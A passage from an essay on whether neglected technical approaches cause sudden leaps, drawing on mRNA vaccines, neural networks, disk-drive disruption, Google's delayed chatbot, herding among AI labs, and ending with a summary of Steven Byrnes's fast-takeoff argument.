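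Anyone could have copied the method for modifying mRNA after 2005, but few tried before 2010, when the Harvard biologist Derrick Rossi used it to reprogramme skin cells and helped to found Moderna. Another company, CureVac, kept using unmodified mRNA. In large Covid trials, the modified-mRNA vaccines from Moderna and from BioNTech and Pfizer were about 94% and 95% effective, while CureVac's was 48% effective. CureVac also gave a smaller dose and tested its vaccine later, against newer variants, so the modification may not explain the whole difference.

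Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. But mRNA vaccines had only a short lead over those made by other methods. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, which uses mRNA, on 2 December 2020 and the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a modified virus, on 30 December.

Chemists had known about pseudouridine since the 1950s, so somebody could have tried the swap in the late 1980s. They would have had little reason to, because immunologists identified the sensors that detect foreign RNA only in the early 2000s. The vaccines also needed tiny fat particles to carry the mRNA into cells, and regulators first approved a drug that used such particles in 2018. More money would probably have brought the vaccines forward by years, but not decades.

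### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. The method was popular in the late 1980s, then lost popularity to techniques that were easier to analyse and often worked better on small datasets. By the early 2000s few funders would support it. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research did, starting a small programme in 2004 under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. The neglect was never complete, since banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s.

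The result that changed opinion came from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program fails on an image if the right label isn't among its five guesses. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, later nicknamed AlexNet, and reached 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

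On AI Impacts' measure, AlexNet was a modest jump. If error was falling by 2.4 points a year, a drop of 10.5 points is 4.4 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of about three and a half years. Grace lists AlexNet among the cases in which she found no robust discontinuity. But the trend is based on only two earlier contests, so it is little more than a guess. There had also been an early sign of what neural networks could do in 2011, when Microsoft researchers used one to cut the word error rate on a standard speech test from 27.4% to 18.5%.

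Rivals took about a year to catch up with the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Most teams in the 2013 contest used neural networks, and the winner beat the 2012 result. By 2014 the best top-five error rate was 6.7%. In the meantime, Google had bought the small company of Geoffrey Hinton, whose team built the 2012 winner.

An academic group could hardly have achieved the Toronto team's result before 2009, and a rich company could have done so only by spending heavily on a method that most experts distrusted. The team trained its network for five or six days on two graphics cards, which together could perform about 3 trillion calculations a second. A fast desktop processor of 2000 could perform perhaps 5 billion, so the same training would have taken it about ten years. A large company with several hundred such machines might have finished in weeks if it could have made them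 work together. It would also have needed over a million labelled photographs, and nobody had assembled such a collection until ImageNet appeared in 2009.

### Three kinds of suddenness

| Case | First clear success | When rivals matched it | Large effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 1903 | About 1908 | From about 1914 |
| Copper-oxide superconductors | 1986 | Within a month of reading the paper | None by 2017 |
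| Blue LEDs | 1993 | After several years | 2010s |
| Modified mRNA | 2005 | About 2010 | 2021 |
| Neural networks for images | 2012 | 2013 | Grew over the next decade |

The aeroplane, the blue LED and modified mRNA each began with a discovery that surprised most experts and then took more than a decade to affect many people. The inventors had a lead of several years, but while their inventions were still of little use. This pattern fits well with Christiano's account of how new technologies develop.

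The successes with copper oxides and neural networks instead attracted many imitators. Progress was very fast because a large, skilled community was ready to switch to the new approach, and the originators lost any lead almost at once. This pattern counts against the claim that crowded fields advance in small steps, but it supports the claim that rivals stay close together.

Yudkowsky worries about a sudden large effect on the world, and none of the five approaches went straight from an idea to such an effect. The mRNA vaccines came closest, but they followed 15 years of published work, and a pandemic created the demand for them.

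The ten large jumps that AI Impacts found give a rough idea of how often it does happen. Nuclear weapons clearly belong in this class, and the Atlantic telegraph of 1866 probably does too. The economist Claudia Steinwender found in *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018) that the telegraph quickly brought cotton prices in Liverpool and New York closer together and increased trade. The intercontinental missile is a debatable case, because few were ready for use until some years after the first test. That makes two or three cases in about two centuries, from a list compiled by looking for abrupt change.

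Grace glanced down a list of scientific discoveries and counted about 70 from the twentieth century that seemed as important as high-temperature superconductivity. Only that discovery and nuclear fission led to any of her ten jumps, and only fission changed the world within a few years. That rate of one in 70 is very rough, since nobody has checked the others one by one.

Slow adoption explains much of this. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Newer technologies spread faster, and software, which needs no factories, can spread faster still. The historical rate may therefore be too low for AI.

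### The approaches that failed

Neglected ideas that failed are hard to find, because people rarely write histories of ideas that came to nothing. Superconductivity research had many such failures. Bednorz and Müller knew of numerous earlier reports of high-temperature superconductors that nobody could reproduce, and Chu says those reports were one reason Bednorz and Müller's own paper attracted little attention at first. Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen in a jar at room temperature, is a better-documented failure. Most physicists dismissed it within months of its announcement in 1989. Google later funded about 30 researchers to look again, and in *Revisiting the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* (2019) they reported no evidence that it works.

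*Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined scientific papers published in 2001 and called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, but their citation counts varied more. They were also less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, so a funder relying on early citations would have tended to overlook them.

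Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans studied millions of biomedical abstracts in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015) and reached a gloomier conclusion for scientists. Papers that made new connections between chemicals received more citations on average, but not enough to make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. An individual scientist therefore has good reason to avoid neglected approaches, even when science as a whole would gain from more people trying them.

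Drug companies face a similar choice. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (2022), Joshua Krieger, Danielle Li and Dimitris Papanikolaou measured how much each candidate drug resembled earlier ones. Novel candidates were less likely to win approval, but the patents behind them were more valuable. Companies that received a financial windfall developed more novel drugs, which suggests they had been avoiding good but risky projects.

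Funding rules can change the number of attempts. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared scientists backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which commits money for years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. It estimated that the institute's support nearly doubled the number of papers in the top 1% by citations, but also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before.

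These studies all count papers or drugs. None of them follows whole approaches, such as gallium nitride, from the first attempt to success or abandonment, so nobody has a reliable success rate for approaches. If the rate were 1%, 20 independent attempts would have an 18% chance of at least one success, and 300 would have a 95% chance. Five successes like the ones above would then imply about 500 attempts, nearly all of them forgotten.

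## Do leading firms overlook new approaches?

Shuji Nakamura chose gallium nitride partly because the big companies had left it alone. The efficient-market argument relies on big companies to find improvements early, so it matters if success makes them miss some. The best-known theory of how that happens is disruptive innovation, which Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School developed from the history of hard disk drives.

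### How small drives beat large ones

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) distinguished sustaining from disruptive innovation. A sustaining innovation improves a product in ways its current customers care about. A disruptive innovation is worse by those customers' standards but has other qualities that a different group of buyers wants. Established disk-drive makers led every sustaining innovation, including a new type of recording head that IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing. But the established firms lost their positions to newcomers that sold smaller drives, generally assembled from standard parts.

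In the late 1970s most hard drives used 14-inch disks and went into mainframe computers, whose makers wanted 300 to 400 megabytes of storage. Between 1978 and 1980 four new companies introduced 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes. This was too little for mainframes, so the companies sold the drives to makers of minicomputers, which were too small for a 14-inch drive. These buyers were willing to pay more per megabyte for a smaller drive.

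The storage in a typical minicomputer grew by about 25% a year, while the capacity of 8-inch drives grew by more than 40%. By the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives held enough data for cheaper mainframes and cost less per megabyte than 14-inch drives. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never made an 8-inch drive, and the rest introduced theirs about two years late. All the 14-inch manufacturers eventually left the industry.

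The same thing happened with 5.25-inch drives, which went into desktop computers, and then with 3.5-inch drives. Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes in early 1985. Its marketers showed them to existing customers, who wanted 40 to 60 megabytes. The small drive could hold only 20, and executives cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987, largely for portable computers, and took in $113 million in its first year. Seagate began shipping its own in early 1988.

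Disk drives improved steadily while the leading firms kept changing. The amount of data that fit on a square inch of disk grew by about 35% a year on average, and the price per megabyte fell by about 5% a quarter for more than twenty years. Leading firms can therefore overlook one approach after another without causing a discontinuity. Other firms were pursuing the neglected approach, and it started out worse than the old one, as Christiano expects of new methods.

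### Unwilling or unable?

Christensen thought the leaders failed because they listened to their customers. In 1962, Arrow had already given a simpler reason for delay, now called the replacement effect. A firm gains less from a new product if the new sales replace sales it was already making.

Suppose an established firm earns $10 million a year from an old product, and a new one would earn $12 million for a firm that had the market to itself. If a newcomer launches the new product, competition leaves the newcomer with $5 million and the established firm with $3 million. An established firm that expects no challenger gains only $2 million by launching the product, compared with the newcomer's $5 million. If it knows a challenger is coming, launching first earns it $12 million instead of $3 million, a gain of $9 million. Economists call launching early to keep out a challenger pre-emption.

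In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) estimated the strength of both motives in the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He used trade records from 1981 to 1998 to estimate how readily buyers would swap one size for the other, what each firm earned, and what costs of innovation would explain the firms' decisions. He then simulated an industry in which firms ignored the effect of new drives on sales of their old ones. Reluctance to replace their own products explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers, even though established firms could innovate at much lower cost and had strong reasons to pre-empt newcomers. An earlier draft, Igami (2013), put the share at 51%.

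The model assumes that every firm correctly foresaw demand and costs. That rules out the mistake Christensen describes, in which managers fail to see how large a new market will become, so some of the 57% that the model treats as deliberate may have been misjudgement. The model also covers only desktop computers, while the first big market for 3.5-inch drives was in portables. Still, much of the delay seems to have been by choice, and a firm that chooses to wait can later change its decision.

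Other firms want to respond but can't. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied products whose parts stay much the same while the connections between them change. A company that makes ceiling fans knows about blades and motors, but a portable fan puts the motor in the room with the user, so size, noise and airflow affect one another in new ways. Once an industry settles on a standard design, companies build their knowledge of how the parts fit together into their departments and routines, and people stop noticing that they rely on it.

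Xerox invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers, yet took almost eight years to bring out a competitive small copier and lost half its market share in that time. Henderson and Clark mainly studied the industry that makes machines for aligning patterns on silicon chips. When Canon brought out a new kind of aligner, engineers at its rival Kasper examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own machine. *The Other Disruption* (2017) counts four such waves of new equipment in that industry and finds that prices stayed stable throughout, so the newcomers weren't winning by selling something cheaper and worse.

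### How often does disruption happen?

The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory in her *New Yorker* article *The Disruption Machine* (2014). According to Slate (2014), she objected that Seagate, the theory's standard example of a disrupted firm, was still a leader in disk drives, while many of the newcomers had failed. She also thought the theory was circular, because it attributes any established company's failure to not having disrupted itself. She added that it predicted poorly, since Christensen expected the iPhone to flop and an investment fund he based on the theory soon collapsed. Slate judged that Lepore chose her examples as selectively as Christensen chose his.

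Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory more systematically in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took 77 cases from two of Christensen's books, consulted at least one expert on each, and checked whether four elements of the theory were present.

| Element | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
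| The products had become better than customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

If the four elements were independent, about four or five of the 77 cases would have had all of them by chance. Seven did, which is not many more, even though Christensen and his co-author had chosen the cases as illustrations. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that the test takes the theory very literally. Most of the misses do come from the second element, which matters little for AI. The third matters more, and it was missing in 30 cases. In one of them, online schools took business that accreditation rules prevented American law schools from pursuing.

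King and Baatartogtokh found a simpler explanation for at least 30% of the cases, which is that newcomers far outnumbered established firms. If five established firms and 45 newcomers each try one idea, and all the ideas are equally promising, a newcomer will have the best one nine times out of ten, even if the established firms overlook nothing. This explanation also fits the disk-drive industry, where 129 firms entered between 1976 and 1995 and 109 of them failed.

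Christensen's own predictions for disk drives also went wrong. He and Joseph Bower warned that firms staying with 2.5-inch drives would lose out to makers of 1.8-inch ones, as earlier leaders had lost out to makers of smaller drives. By 1995 newcomers held 98% of the small market for 1.8-inch drives, whose largest early use was in portable heart monitors. By 2015 manufacturers had stopped making 1.8-inch drives, and 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry.

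### Google before ChatGPT

In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. It introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and its main rivals. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later.

In January 2020 Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena, which scored 79% on a test of whether its replies were sensible and specific. People scored 86%, and the best of the other chatbots tested scored 56%. Google didn't release Meena. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind Google's chatbots, pressed for a public version and, after executives refused, left in 2021 to found Character.AI, as Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023.

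Google announced a stronger chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. In August 2022 Google let members of the public sign up to try LaMDA, but only in a few set exercises, one of which was limited to conversation about dogs.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. This jump in use came with only a small technical advance, since OpenAI had been selling software developers access to similar models for months.

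Google had chosen not to release a general chatbot. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, said the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because mistakes could damage its reputation, according to CNBC. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

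The replacement effect gave Google another reason to wait. Search advertising brought in $162 billion in 2022, 57% of Alphabet's revenue. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. A popular chatbot would therefore have replaced some searches that carried advertising with answers that cost more and had no ads. OpenAI had no search business to lose. Google executives cited the company's reputation when they explained the delay, so how much this motive mattered is a guess.

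Google also could not catch up quickly once it had decided to compete. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023, and Google had nothing equal to it that spring or summer. On the *Latent Space* podcast in 2024, David Luan, who had worked at both companies, blamed Google's practice of giving each researcher an allowance of computing time, which he said made it hard to devote enough of it to one very large model.

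PaLM shows that Google could overcome this, but Alphabet's strengths were split between two laboratories. Google Brain had trained PaLM, while DeepMind had built Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human ratings much as ChatGPT did. Alphabet had the parts but had not organised itself to combine them, which is the kind of problem Henderson and Clark described. It merged the two laboratories in April 2023.

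Google co-founder Sergey Brin acknowledged at Stanford in December 2025 that the company had invested too little in the transformer after publishing it, and had been too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things.

### Back to the frontier

| Date | Event | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain | Under 4 months |
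| 6 December 2023 | Google announces Gemini Ultra, which beats GPT-4 on most standard tests | 12 months |
| 8 February 2024 | The public can use Gemini Ultra | 14 months |
| 1 August 2024 | A Gemini model takes first place on Chatbot Arena, where users compare unlabelled answers | 20 months |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro takes first place there by about 40 points | 28 months |

A 40-point advantage on Chatbot Arena means users prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time, so the race was close even then. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 lasted about 11 months, measured from GPT-4's public release to Gemini Ultra's. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and its lead was about 16 months if measured from that date to the announcement of Gemini Ultra.

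OpenAI kept its lead in users for much longer. In October 2025 it reported 800 million people using ChatGPT every week, while Google reported 650 million using its Gemini app every month. But Google did not flounder as Christensen's theory would suggest. Its search advertising brought in $198 billion in 2024, 22% more than in 2022. In December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT.

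Google recovered much faster than Xerox, probably because it already employed people who understood the technology, designed its own AI chips and could afford to correct mistakes. In August 2024 it rehired Shazeer as part of a licensing deal with Character.AI that reportedly cost $2.7 billion. Google also knew what to copy, because anyone could use ChatGPT. A newcomer's lead would probably last longer if the established firms had no experience with its approach, or if the newcomer kept its best system private.

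This case weakens the assumption that many funded actors pursue each visible gain. The company best placed to build a public chatbot had known about the opportunity for nearly three years without pursuing it, and its size did not make it act sooner. But the case supports the assumption that rivals can catch up quickly, at least if about a year counts as quick.

### Gaps at today's leading labs

OpenAI is now an established firm with a very popular product, and some of its researchers have described the kind of pressure Christensen would expect. Jerry Tworek, who helped lead its work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 and said he wanted to explore research that is hard to do at OpenAI. A month later the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former employees, that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers on other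 projects said managers often refused their requests for computing time. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this and said long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power.

Meta made a similar choice more openly. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, its long-standing research lab, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, announced the next month he was leaving to start a company. He has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he wants to build systems that learn how the physical world works, partly from video.

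These reports show that some approaches get less money at the leading laboratories than their supporters would like, but this would also be true if the laboratories were choosing well. People who leave tend to believe in the work their employer turned down. Their departure can also help correct the neglect, because someone with Tworek's or LeCun's reputation can raise money elsewhere. Approaches whose supporters are unknown are the most likely to stay neglected.

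Programming tools are a recent example with a clearer outcome. OpenAI's Codex model powered GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI programming assistant, in 2021. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped offering Codex as a separate model to most customers, since its newer chat models could also write code. Its rival Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that carries out programming tasks on the user's own computer, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool within two months. Despite this short technical lead, Anthropic built a large business, and it reported that by November 2025 Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

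Neglected ideas may now be harder for outsiders to pick up than the transformer was. OpenAI could build on Google's design because Google had published it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some of its important papers on generative AI by six months. If a laboratory neither pursues nor publishes an idea, its rivals have to discover it or hire someone who already knows it.

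## Are AI developers all searching in the same place?

The chance that someone finds an unpublished idea depends on how many companies are looking and how much their approaches differ. Herding, in which researchers or firms choose an approach because others chose it, reduces that variety and can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly.

### Why rivals copy one another

Other people's choices are evidence, so it can be rational to follow them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose labs choose one after another between approaches A and B. Each has run a private experiment that points to the better approach 60% of the time, and can see what earlier labs chose but not what they found. If the first two labs choose A, the third should choose A even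 if its own experiment favoured B, because two results outweigh one. Every later lab is in the same position, so the later experiments don't affect any lab's choice.

If labs trust their own experiment whenever the other evidence is tied, the crowd ends up on the worse approach 31% of the time, no matter how many labs there are. If 101 labs instead published their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 2% of the time. A cascade rests on so little evidence that one convincing public result can reverse it, which may partly explain why computer vision switched to neural networks so quickly after 2012.

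Investors also put pressure on AI developers to search in the same place. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models managers who care about their reputations. A manager's failure looks more like bad luck than incompetence when everyone else fails too, so managers may ignore their own information and copy others. AI developers publish scores on many of the same benchmarks, and a lab that spends a year on an unusual approach may have no better score to show for it.

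Chips narrow the choice of ideas even for a lab with unusual opinions. Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

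The hardware lottery can also hold ideas back. Researchers designed capsule networks to fix weaknesses in standard image networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so designers concentrated on methods that already had many users. Each generation of chips then made those methods even cheaper to run.

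Staff carry methods from one company to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and California law voids most agreements that would stop an engineer from joining a competitor. This movement helps rivals catch up, but it also makes their methods more alike.

Researchers can crowd onto the same problem even if they don't copy each other, because each may expect to gain more there than on a less crowded one. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows this with two researchers and two problems. Suppose one problem is worth 150 and the other 100. One researcher working alone on either has a 50% chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 75% chance. If they split up, the expected value of their work is 75 + 50 = 125. If both take the more valuable problem, it is 112.5. But each expects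 half of that, 56.25, which is more than the 50 from switching to the other problem. So both stay, and society loses 12.5 in expected value.

The model applies to AI labs only by analogy, because it describes a choice between problems, whereas labs mostly choose between approaches to the same problem. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found a similar distortion, in which firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries. Some people partly correct the crowding by looking for uncrowded fields, as Nakamura did with gallium nitride.

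### How many independent searchers are there?

Suppose N labs each estimate how promising an idea is, and the errors of any two labs have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging the N estimates is then as accurate as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 6 labs count as | 20 labs count as | 100 labs count as | Upper limit |
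|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between labs is 0.5, going from six labs to twenty adds about as much as a fifth of one independent lab would.

The formula is exact for averaging opinions, but it can underestimate how much additional labs help in a search, where only one lab has to try the right thing. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of trying a particular neglected idea. If twenty labs decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one tries it. If instead all the labs make the same choice half the time and decide independently the other half, which also gives a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to 49%, about the same as for six independent labs. A few labs that reliably make their own choices can therefore matter more than a larger number that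 usually follow others.

Nobody appears to have measured how correlated AI labs' research choices are. The closest measurements are of the answers their models give. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated betting markets in which ten copies of one language model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together, the ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

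Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the formula, the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. One likely reason is that all three learned from much of the same internet text.

According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), such results depend heavily on the baseline. Even models that have nothing in common tend to fail on the same hard questions, so some agreement is not evidence of monoculture. Two labs could also pursue quite different research while their models give similar answers. The results would matter more if labs let their models choose which experiments to run.

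### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI preprints into topics and measured how evenly the papers were spread across them and how different the topics were from one another. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure, and it concentrated on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Some leading American universities, including Stanford and MIT, were among the institutions with the least diverse research. The data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

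More recent data cover computer science as a whole. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured how much the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers overlapped. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, while physics and mathematics hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to computer science's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. The trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. A growing share of AI papers could make computer science narrower even if AI research itself is not narrowing.

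Size may also make a field more conservative. Chu and Evans studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They called a paper disruptive if it tended to displace the work it built on. They estimated that 49% of papers are disruptive in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in a field publishing 100,000. They argue that this happens because overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, and because too many new ideas compete for attention at once.

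Larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers in total. As a field grows from 1,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share among the 5% most disruptive falls from 8.8% to 0.6%, so the number of such papers rises only about sevenfold, from about 88 a year to 600. Chu and Evans could not rule out causes other than field size, and citation measures of disruption are fragile.

AI may also be partly exempt from this conservatism. According to a blog post about *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), new tools can still spread fast if a small lab can check that they work. Deep learning is one of the post's two examples. This suggests that a large field accepts better benchmark scores quickly, even though it is slow to accept new theories.

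The designs of leading models have become more alike. Most are transformers, and many now use a mixture of experts, which divides part of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each piece of text. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai among the developers whose leading open models use it. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard combination of design choices for large models. The open questions it lists are narrower, such as whether to alternate transformer layers with layers of another type. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about their designs, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for them.

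Similar designs don't prove herding, because engineers who never looked at one another's work might also settle on the same design if it were the best one. Airliners look alike for this reason. To tell herding from independent convergence, someone would need to know how well the abandoned designs would have done with the same funding.

### The critics and the companies they started

Three of the best-known researchers in AI think most of the industry is searching in the wrong place. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that scaling, which means training ever larger models on more data, had led everyone to do the same thing. He said there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do, so they can excel on a test and then fail when the situation changes.

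Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. He had told Patel two months earlier that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He thinks an intelligent system needs a goal and must keep learning from experience while people use it.

LeCun's objection concerns the data. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his July 2026 argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from text. In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, for a total of roughly 10^14 bytes. That is about as much as the text used to train a large model. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical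 and people blind from birth grow up intelligent.

Investors have given several such critics a great deal of money. Nvidia invested in Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in July 2026. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, put the investment at $5 billion and the company's value at about $32 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, notes that SSI has no product and plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion. If the headline is right and SSI releases a language model, its approach may be closer to its rivals' than Sutskever's criticisms suggest.

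*Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion and is building world models, which predict what will happen next in physical surroundings. The article also reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 found current world models still brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026) reports that in October LeCun and Randall Balestriero said a small model well supplied with data had formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. That would be a striking gain in efficiency, but it wouldn't show that the model is useful as a product.

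Begeek's *World models* (2026) finds that companies in this area say little about what they will sell, probably to keep rivals from copying them. One of these companies is World Labs, founded in 2024 by Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet. It agreed in September 2026 to become part of the chipmaker AMD and expects the deal to close by the end of the year (World Labs, 2026).

Sutton's idea of learning from experience has backers too. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that he was seeking about $1 billion. A smaller company, Induction Labs, trained a model on experience the model found for itself. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that this model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal.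 This is one benchmark, and OpenAI had released stronger models by then.

None of these companies has yet built a system that outperforms language models at a broad range of work. Their funding does show that investors will pay for alternatives, as Christiano would expect, at least when a famous researcher is raising the money. SSI and AMI Labs together have raised about $8 billion, which is still small for the industry and roughly what Nvidia takes in every six days.

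The alternatives are also less independent than their founders' arguments suggest. SSI mostly used Google's chips before the Nvidia deal, and World Labs trains on AMD's graphics chips. An approach that runs badly on all three companies' chips would struggle at either company. Many of the people working on the alternatives also come from the same few laboratories. Some have lost faith in language models, such as Louis Castricato, who felt he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying them, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

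### Byrnes's brain in a box

Steven Byrnes thinks a small group could find the decisive approach and reach superintelligence before the rest of the world noticed. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) starts from the claim that language models will never become AGI. His test for AGI is whether an AI can found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Since people can do this, he reasons, some algorithm can too.

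Byrnes uses the human brain as evidence that the algorithm for intelligence is fairly simple. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data, and evolution changed it little between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and ourselves. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which the brain evolved to do. Byrnes concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that researchers haven't found it yet.

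He then argues that the algorithm needs very little computation. Based on his estimates of what the brain computes, he guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and even train it from scratch. If so, tens of thousands of groups could afford to build one.

The most unusual step in Byrnes's argument is his guess that 0 to 30 person-years of work will remain once the new approach starts to look important, so ten people might finish in three years or less. He says the scenario *AI 2027* allows for millions of person-years to make the same progress with language models. He expects this difference because language models become useful quickly by imitating human text but are then hard to improve. A system that learns for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, has to reach human understanding without that head start, and Byrnes thinks whatever took it that far would take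 it further with little extra work.

He expects the transition to take at most two years, and possibly a single training run. Nobody would have sold the intermediate versions, because language models would have been better at everything those versions could do. His argument rejects the assumption that partial versions are valuable, and it doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

### "Someone would have found it already"

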